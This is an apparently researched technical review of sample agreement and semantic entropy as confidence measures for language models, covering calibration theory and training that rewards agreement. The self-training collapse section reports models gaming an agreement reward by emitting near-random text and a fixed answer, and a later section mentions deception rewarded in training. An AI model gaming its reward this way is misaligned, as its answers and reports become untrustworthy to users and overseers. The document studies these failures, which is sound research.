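Current models solve small puzzles of this kind almost every time, so researchers can study variation among correct answers separately from error. Wang, Insulla and Montanari used 100 puzzles from five families, and each puzzle had three to eight valid solutions. They gave the puzzles to 104 adults in the United States and sampled 100 answers per puzzle from each of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). People's answers were valid 90.5% of the time, and each model's were valid at least 98% of the time.

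The study discarded wrong answers and calculated the entropy of the rest, divided by the logarithm of the number of valid solutions. A score of 0 means that every answer was the same solution, and 1 means that the answers were spread evenly over all the valid ones. The averages were:

| Puzzle | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
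| Maze: find a shortest path | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks: place rooks so that none share a row or column | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper: name a cell whose status the clues settle | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku: find one legal cell for a given digit | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People varied more than every model in all five families. However, the human figures measure variation between 104 people who each solved a puzzle once, and the model figures between repeated answers from one model. A single person might choose the same Sudoku cell every time, so the comparison does not show that people are less sure of their answers.

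The differences between the models matter more for confidence scores. On a puzzle with five valid solutions, GPT's Sudoku score of 0.02 corresponds to a semantic entropy of 0.03, and Gemini's arithmetic score of 0.63 corresponds to 1.01. A fixed cut-off could classify the first as near certainty and the second as a guess, although nearly all of both models' answers were valid. Lower entropy also did not go with higher accuracy. Claude had the highest average entropy of the three models, and 99.6% to 99.8% of its answers to the main puzzles were valid, depending on the settings, compared with 98.0% to 99.4% for GPT, which had the lowest entropy.

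Some of the concentration comes from preferences unrelated to validity. In mazes, both people and models favoured paths with fewer turns. In arithmetic, both favoured solutions that combine two pairs of numbers, such as (4 + 8) × (6 − 4), over solutions such as 4 × (8 + 4 − 6). The models tended to place rooks on cells that appear in many valid solutions, while people showed no clear preference for these cells.

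The models' choices also depended on how the puzzle looked. Reflecting a Minesweeper or Sudoku board, or outlining some of its cells, changed which solutions they chose, although the set of valid solutions stayed the same. A model can therefore give one answer in nearly every sample and switch to another when someone mirrors the board, which resampling with a fixed prompt would not reveal.

Low entropy on such puzzles shows that a model usually gives the same solution, but it is weak evidence of the model's confidence that the solution is valid. The support for this is indirect, because the study did not test whether entropy predicts errors, and the models made too few errors to test this well. The models were also told to give "the first correct answer that comes to mind", which may have encouraged habitual choices.

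### Agreement by chance

When a puzzle has few possible answers, the agreement share can be high even if the model is guessing. Five random answers to a yes-or-no puzzle can come in 32 equally likely sequences. All five answers match in 2 of these, four match in 10, and only three match in 20. The average agreement share is

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6) / 32 = 0.69

An agreement share of 0.69 looks like moderate confidence, but here it is what pure guessing produces. This chance floor falls as the number of options or samples rises:

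| Possible answers | Average share, five random samples | Average share, ten random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With five samples, the share is always at least 0.2. The last row, which has as many possible answers as an AIME problem, is close to that minimum, so there is almost no accidental agreement.

A small number of options also forces wrong answers to agree. If six of ten samples are wrong on a yes-or-no puzzle, all six give the same answer, and that answer wins the vote. Gui and colleagues use this constraint to narrow their estimates of voting accuracy. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test, recording the answer options and the number of samples without an answer cut the range of possible accuracies by more than half.

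The number of possible answers depends on what counts as the answer. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver works out who is who from their statements. One example in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) has six people, so there are 64 possible answers, only one of which fits the statements. Five random guesses at the whole solution have an average agreement share of 0.23. If the question is only whether a particular person is a liar, the average is 0.69 again.

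### Correcting for the number of options

A simple correction rescales the agreement share so that random guessing averages 0 and complete agreement scores 1:

corrected share = (share − chance floor) / (1 − chance floor)

Statisticians correct agreement between human raters in a similar way, for example with Cohen's kappa. With five samples, the correction gives:

| Samples that agree | Two options | Four options | 1,000 options |
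|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three matching answers out of five are weak evidence of a preference on a yes-or-no puzzle, where at least three must always match, but strong evidence on a puzzle with 1,000 possible answers.

The bottom row shows a limit of the correction. Complete agreement always scores 1, even when it happens by chance. Five random answers all match on average once in 16 attempts with two options and once in 256 with four. Drawing more samples makes chance agreement rarer, and ten random yes-or-no answers all match only once in 512 attempts.

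An alternative is to calculate the fraction of pairs of samples that match. Random guessing among k options gives an average of 1/k regardless of the number of samples, so this fraction is easier to compare across experiments.

Semantic entropy also needs adjusting, because its maximum is 0.69 with two options and 1.39 with four. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of options puts both cases on a scale from 0 to 1. But five random yes-or-no answers have an average entropy of 0.58, or 83% of the maximum, so a model that is guessing still looks slightly more confident than it should.

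These corrections matter when a test mixes puzzles with different numbers of options, or when a cut-off chosen on one kind of puzzle is applied to another. If every puzzle has the same number of options, correcting the agreement share leaves the AUROC unchanged.

They also assume that a guessing model chooses each option equally often. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time whatever the puzzle has an average agreement share of 0.90 over five samples, far above the floor of 0.69. A preference for options in a particular position can have the same effect. A researcher would have to measure such preferences on puzzles the model cannot solve to find the right floor for it. Even then, agreement above the floor shows only that the answers are not random.

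### Evidence from puzzle experiments

Few studies have directly tested agreement among sampled answers as a confidence score on logic puzzles, crosswords or Countdown, a number game like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. Most of the available results concern related questions, such as whether voting improves accuracy.

Logic grid puzzles would suit a direct test. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 puzzles for *ZebraLogic* in which the solver uses clues to match people in a row of houses with drinks, hobbies and other attributes. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so valid answers cannot differ. The number of possible arrangements runs from four in the smallest grids to about 10¹⁷ in the largest, so chance agreement on the whole grid is a concern only for the smallest. Majority voting improved accuracy only a little, and models still failed on large puzzles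 when one correct solution among 128 samples counted as success. These results do not show whether models solved the puzzles on which their answers agreed most.

The evidence is weaker still for number puzzles. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) added a score for agreement among samples to a method that searches through partial solutions. GPT-3.5's success rate on the Game of 24 rose from 40% to 44%, which is only two more of the 50 games.

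Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, provide early evidence from 46 multiple-choice questions about probability puzzles and paradoxes. One asks for the chance that Mr Smith's other child is a girl, given that he has two children and one is a boy. Random guessing would be right 39% of the time. After each answer, they asked the model to think again carefully and recorded whether it changed its answer:

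| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Answers kept | Accuracy when kept | Accuracy of new answer when changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 87% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 35% | 75% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 61% | 65% | 67% | 31% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral were right much more often when they kept an answer than when they switched to another, but for GPT-4o there was little difference. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 46 questions.

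Keeping an answer under questioning also differs from giving it again in a fresh sample, because the model can see its first answer and may treat the request as a hint that it was wrong. On a separate set of two-option logic questions, GPT-4 Turbo changed 88% of its answers, whereas random guessing would have changed about half, so the request itself evidently pushed the model to switch. The experiment therefore suggests that whether a model keeps its answer can help indicate whether the answer is correct, but it does not measure agreement among independent samples.

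The most recent figures on repeated answers come from cryptic crosswords, where each clue combines a definition with wordplay such as an anagram. *DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that solved all seven puzzles of the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship without an error. In a separate experiment, Chatterjee gave two of the system's models the same prompt twice for each of 463 clues. Among the clues where both runs finished, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its answer on 99.7% and Claude Fable 5 on 96.7%. In the first run, 98.5% of Gemini's completed answers and 95.0% of Claude's were right.

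High consistency went with high accuracy here, and accidental agreement is very unlikely when an answer can be almost any word of the right length. But these are overall averages, and they do not show whether the clues on which a model changed its answer were the ones it got wrong. They also leave out unfinished runs, about a quarter of Gemini's and 13% to 15% of Claude's. Many of the missing clues were probably hard. When Chatterjee allowed Gemini more time, the 55 answers that took between 90 and 180 seconds were right only 38% of the time. Counting only completed pairs therefore probably makes the models look more consistent than they would be on all the clues.

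Crosswords also show that only a reliable checker makes agreement unnecessary. Chatterjee examined an earlier system that sampled 20 answers per clue from a small model and had another language model write a program to prove that the wordplay led to each answer. On 200 clues, choosing the answer with the most successful proofs was right 14% of the time, while choosing the most frequent answer was right 28%. In his own trials with a newer model, the checker rejected correct answers whose wordplay did not fit its fixed list of operations and produced false justifications for wrong ones. A program can check a Game of 24 solution with certainty, but no comparable test exists for a cryptic clue, so agreement among samples remains useful there.

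## Whether the degree of agreement matches the rate of correctness

The agreement share can separate right answers from wrong ones without matching the rate of correctness. When the two do match, the model is semantically calibrated. For such a model, among questions where the largest group of answers with the same meaning holds 70% of the samples, that group's answer is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) test this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and checking whether the largest group's answer is right.

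The table shows how three imaginary models might do, with 100 questions in each row:

| Agreement share | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model | Right answers, underconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 35 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Accuracy rises with agreement for all three models, but only for the first can a user read the share as a probability.

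Calibration also depends on temperature. If a model gives two one-word answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, these become 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. A model calibrated at the first temperature will look overconfident at the second, although its most likely answer is the same. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, point out that most earlier work tested only discrimination. They found that fixing the temperature in advance, as is usual, leaves confidence miscalibrated, and they propose adjusting it instead.

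### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. It doesn't specify which answers are equivalent or how confident the model should be, so there is no obvious reason for the model's agreement share to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation.

The first step links calibration to the quantity that pretraining minimises. This is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the real text. Suppose that on questions with an agreement share of 0.7, the largest group is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on choosing between this group and all other answers is

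−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the group's probability to 0.6 on all these questions, its loss would fall to 0.673. It could lower the probability this way by multiplying the probability of every wording in the group by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any rule for grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. A more general version of the theorem covers nearly calibrated models.

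The second step is to assume that if a simple change to the model's outputs would lower the loss, pretraining should already have made it. Earlier theory on simpler networks partly supports this assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models. The assumption would also explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident. Developers often keep training a classifier while its accuracy improves, even if its loss on new images gets worse, whereas developers of language models closely watch the loss on new text.

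The third step asks when the adjustment is easy for a language model, which has to make it one token at a time. Suppose a model's answers to a question mean "Paris" 70% of the time, and it should reduce this to 60%. Its first token might be one of three:

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will mean Paris | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
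| It's | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 |

Each adjusted probability is proportional to the original times 1 − 0.36g, where g is the chance in the third column. "It's" becomes slightly more likely because it leads to Paris less often than the model's answers do overall. If the model begins with "It's", the same rule lowers the chance of Paris at the next step from 0.60 to 0.49. The total for Paris is then 0.34 + 0.52 × 0.49, or 0.60, as required.

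To make this adjustment, the model must estimate, before writing anything, how likely each opening is to end in its most common answer. The adjustment doesn't require information about which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could compute the adjusted probabilities from these estimates, but they don't prove that training would find such an addition, so this step also has only partial support.

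The theory makes three predictions. Base models, which have had no post-training, should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training that optimises something other than cross-entropy can break the calibration. A chain of thought can also break it, because a model usually can't predict what answer its reasoning will reach before writing it.

The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that the answers in that text are correct. If the text repeats a popular misconception, a model can lower its loss by repeating it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, to be an exception.

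### Testing base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (The paper calls the Google models Gemini, but it lists the open models Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.) They used four datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, while GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 contain mathematics problems, most of them competition-level in OpenMathInstruct-2. The researchers gave the models five worked examples in the prompt and told them to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

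For mathematics, a program compared the final answers in short phrases and chains of thought. For factual questions, Qwen3-14B extracted a short answer from each sample and judged which answers were equivalent. The measure of calibration was a smoothed ECE, which behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence, as the theory predicts. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies had found that calibration improves with size, but they measured it on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the option letters.

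The errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern:

| Model | Base, short phrase | Base, full sentence | Base, chain of thought | Post-trained, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

When the post-trained versions answered directly, their calibration errors were about 0.5 for full sentences and 0.95 for short phrases. An error of 0.95 is possible only if nearly all the samples agree and nearly all the agreed answers are wrong. A problem with the answer format may explain part of this surprisingly high error.

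To find out which kind of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses cross-entropy, like pretraining, and DPO does not.

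Training for reward tends to cause overconfidence. Suppose a model can narrow a type of question down to two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the first answer in 60% of its samples. If training instead awards one point for each correct answer, a model that gives the first answer with probability q scores 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) on average, which is highest when q is 1. The best policy for that reward therefore gives the first answer every time, even though it is wrong on 40% of the questions.

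In the abstract of the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "instruction-tuning procedures" for breaking calibration. In the 2025 version, they had named reinforcement learning. The broader wording covers DPO, but it could also suggest that fine-tuning on examples is equally harmful, which the Mistral comparison does not support.

### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

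With a chain of thought, base models were badly underconfident on both mathematics datasets, while most post-trained models were overconfident. On GSM8K, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, even when it held only a modest share of the samples. For example, if 55% of a model's solutions reach the correct answer and the rest make different mistakes, the correct answer will be the most common in nearly every set of 50 samples, but its agreement share will be only about 0.55.

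Whether this counts as underconfidence depends on which answer the user receives. The share is far too low as an estimate of the chance that the majority answer is right. But if the system returns one random solution, the share is accurate, because that solution has a 55% chance of being correct. A system that samples once to answer and again to measure confidence should therefore not adjust the share upwards.

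The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics is not the cause. According to the theory, the difference comes from timing. To raise the share from 0.55 towards 1, a model would have to favour the opening words of solutions that will end in the majority answer, but at that point it can't predict which openings those are. Reasoning is useful because it lets a model reach answers that it could not have given at once, but this also removes the condition for calibration.

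Post-trained models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A correction fitted on easy problems could therefore make calibration worse on hard ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly. They trained a small add-on to a base model to predict the full model's answers, right or wrong, without first working through the reasoning. They then measured the gap between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which equals the add-on's average log loss minus the model's semantic entropy. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles on GSM8K, the models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated.

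This test needs no correct answers, so it could detect poor calibration on questions without marked answers. However, the evidence for it consists of 15 points from one dataset. The points with large gaps were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences. Much of the correlation therefore reflects the known difference between reasoning and answering directly. The smallest model is the main evidence that predictability matters beyond that difference.

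### Rewarding agreement without correct answers

If agreement tends to go with correctness, training a model to agree with itself might make it more accurate. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics, the reward normally comes from comparing each final answer with a known solution. Several methods published in 2025 instead base the reward on agreement among the model's own samples.

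Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, call their version Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It groups a model's answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. If seven answers divide 4, 2 and 1, the rewards are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The average reward is 0.43, and it rises to a maximum of 1 when all the answers have the same meaning, so higher rewards generally go with lower semantic entropy.

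They trained mathematics models on 20,000 problems and general models on 18,000 questions from several subjects, without showing them any correct answers. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model and test | Before training | Rewarded for agreement | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five mathematics tests | 28.1 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
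| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

Some of the gain on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, probably comes from learning how to present an answer. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained 7B and 14B models to 46.8% and 51.4%. Training on agreement still beat these scores, but by a much smaller margin than the table suggests.

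Zhang and colleagues also counted how often at least one of k attempts was right. Training helped when k was small, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained model caught up and sometimes did better. They conclude that training mainly makes the model choose solutions it could already produce.

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses a simpler reward. For each problem, the most common final answer becomes the label, and a sample earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The method trains the model on the same questions it will be tested on, without their answers. One model reached 40.2% on AIME 2024 and 83.4% on MATH-500 after this training.

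In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied the same majority reward to larger training sets, with 32 samples per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at roughly double its original level. When the training problems came from the MATH and AIME collections, the model did about as well as one trained with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained with correct answers.

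A model can make these improvements without learning any new mathematics. If a calibrated model has an agreement share of 0.7 on every question, its majority answer is right on 70% of them. A single sample is right at most 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 when the majority answer is right, plus at most 0.3 × 0.3 when it is wrong). If training makes the model always give its majority answer, single-sample accuracy rises to 70%. But the agreement share is now 1 on every question, so calibration error rises from 0 to 0.3 and the AUROC is 0.5.

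The results of Shafayat and colleagues fit this account. They found that training a model on a test's own questions improved its majority-vote answers relatively little.

### How self-training collapses

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward for agreement jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This gets the maximum reward because a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly.

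*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems and received full reward. On a problem asking for the amount of sucrose in a solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then answered 0.

Collapse sometimes does less damage to the reasoning than this. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models performed similarly on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after majority-reward training collapsed on mathematics. It attributes this to the model learning to put a fixed wrong answer in the answer box, while the reasoning before it stays largely intact.

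Even without a fixed answer to everything, the majority reward strengthens whichever answer leads at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether it is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how fast this can happen. If the majority answer has probability p, one full round of optimisation raises it to

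p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The proof assumes that the same answer stays in the lead, which is more likely with many samples.

He and colleagues tested five rewards based on agreement or on token probabilities, using a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. All five raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. Carefully tuning the majority reward delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but didn't prevent it. In a separate experiment, they trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward based on the probability of the whole response. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. In the other three, its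 most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training a model on wrong answers can still help it solve other problems. When He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Their explanation is that the general tendency to favour likely answers carried over to problems where the likely answer was right.

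Small training sets are also safer. Shafayat and colleagues saw no fall in accuracy when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model's sampled answers soon agree on all 30, so every sample earns the same reward and the model has nothing more to learn from it. But agreement on those problems no longer indicates which answers are right.

Several changes delay or avoid collapse on larger sets. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of the data. Training was also more stable when the majority labels came from the original model and stayed fixed, or when it used only the easiest third of the problems, which they could choose by high initial agreement, without correct answers. EMPO skips questions with very high or very low semantic entropy, partly to avoid strengthening confident mistakes.

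These measures limit the damage, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons a majority label can be wrong. The first is that there are too few samples. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, five samples produce a wrong majority in 32% of cases, and 65 samples in only about 5%. The second is that the model's most common answer is wrong, in which case extra samples only make the wrong label more certain. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tracks the leading answer's share and how often the lead changes for each problem during training, and intervenes before the correct answer disappears from the samples.

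Agreement is a useful measure because samples from a model that has not been trained for agreement tend to agree more when the model has learned something relevant to the question. Training that rewards agreement directly can make samples agree even when the model has learned nothing relevant.

### Rewarding agreement only among correct answers

If correct answers are available during training, a reward can encourage agreement on right answers and discourage it on wrong ones. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, do this with a method called Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). The reward for each sample is

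correctness + λ × calibration reward

where correctness is 1 or 0. For a right answer, the calibration reward is the fraction of the other samples that agree with it. For a wrong answer, it is the fraction that disagree. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose a model gives eight answers: three are right, four repeat the same wrong answer, and one is wrong in a different way. With λ = 1, the rewards are:

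| Answer | Other samples that agree | Correctness | Calibration reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 of 7 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 3 of 7 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lone wrong answer | 0 of 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ordinary correctness reward would give 0 to all five wrong answers, so it would not train the model to stop repeating the same mistake. CSR gives the repeated mistake the lowest reward.

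The calibration reward cannot work alone, because when few answers are right, a model can earn nearly full reward by making its wrong answers all different. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, training on this reward alone reduced accuracy from 19% to about 3%. Even with the combined reward, late in training the only right answer among eight earns 1.0, while a wrong answer that matches no other earns 1.2. This may partly explain why CSR raised that model's accuracy to 27%, while the correctness reward alone raised it to 31%.

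Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. They compared CSR with the correctness reward and with two methods that train verbalized confidence, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC, averaged over the four datasets:

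| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness reward | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

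CSR had the best average on both measures for every model, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral was tiny. The largest improvements were on HotpotQA, where Llama's ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.098 and its AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.913. Calibration also improved on the three datasets not used in training, but unevenly, and Mistral's ECE on MS MARCO was still 0.251. The correctness reward barely changed calibration here, so training for reward does not always harm calibration as much as the Mistral comparison with DPO might suggest. These models may have had less calibration to lose because they had already gone through post-training.

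Yu and colleagues define confidence as e^(−semantic entropy), so their ECE figures are not comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. If nine of ten answers agree, the agreement share is 0.9, but this formula gives a confidence of 0.72.

The AUROC comparison gives agreement-based scores an advantage over verbalized confidence. For the original models, the correctness reward and CSR, Yu and colleagues count a question as correct if at least half of the 16 samples are right. A question on which no answer reaches half is therefore always counted as wrong, so the level of agreement partly determines the label it is supposed to predict. Verbalized confidence is instead tested on whether it predicts that one separately chosen answer is right. The comparison between CSR and the original models is fairer. CSR also had a higher AUROC than the original models under four other ways of calculating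 confidence from the same samples.

The reward does not guarantee calibration. Suppose a model has one plausible answer to a type of question, and that answer is right 70% of the time. With λ = 1, giving it in every sample earns an average of 1.40, while giving it in 70% of samples and spreading the rest across different answers earns about 1.20. Complete agreement earns the most whenever the answer is right more than half the time, and below that threshold it is best to spread out all the samples. A model that maximised this reward would therefore be overconfident on the 70% questions. The experiments found lower ECE after limited training, and longer training could undo some of that improvement.

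Yu and colleagues tested only questions with short answers. The method also requires judging, throughout training, whether pairs of samples mean the same thing. Replacing the language-model judge with a measure of word overlap changed the average ECE by less than 0.01 for each model, but lowered the average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. Most of that drop came from longer answers, where two correct sentences may share few words.

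## When samples agree on a wrong answer

Sebastian Farquhar describes the main limit of semantic entropy in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's press release for the 2024 *Nature* study: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He adds that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

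Consistent errors can come from learned misconceptions, repeated reasoning mistakes, deception rewarded in training, or the order of the options in a multiple-choice test. Farquhar and colleagues argue that errors with different causes need separate remedies.

Drawing more samples does not reveal the error, because it only measures the model's output distribution more precisely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.98. Ten samples will all agree 82% of the time, and with thousands of samples the semantic entropy settles at about 0.10. A right answer with the same probability gets the same score.

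### How existing scores handle consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested several confidence scores on consistent errors alone. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as consistent if all 16 answers entailed one another. They then measured how well each score separated right answers from consistent errors, and right answers from the remaining errors. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ:

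| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition. Every consistent error has a single meaning group, so right answers can only tie with it or look less certain. P(True) does better than chance, so a model's assessment of an answer can contain some information that its samples lack. The probes do better still, but they need training on answers marked right or wrong.

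Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy's overall AUROC depends on the mix of these errors. With the averages in the table, it would be 0.80 if a fifth of a model's errors were consistent and 0.67 if half were. Semantic entropy could therefore become less useful as models improve, even if it detects inconsistent errors as well as before.

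### An audit on GPQA and AIME

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a July 2026 audit by Kaihua Ding, tested the agreement share on difficult questions from the AIME contests and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each compared two model sizes or two prompting styles. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

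The audit measured the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the questions in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows four of the set-ups. All columns except the last are for GPQA, and "high agreement" means a share of at least 0.8:

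| Model | Average agreement share | Majority answer right | Results with high agreement | Wrong among those | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

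Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with each other most, but the model was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. When at least 80% of its samples for a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Accepting only these answers would raise accuracy only from 48% to 52% and would mean rejecting nearly a quarter of all answers. About 35% of the rejected answers would be correct.

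Chain of thought improved GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on both tests, but there is only weak evidence that it made agreement more informative. In a separate comparison on 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True). The intervals around these figures are wide, and only 39 of the 50 verbalized confidences were readable.

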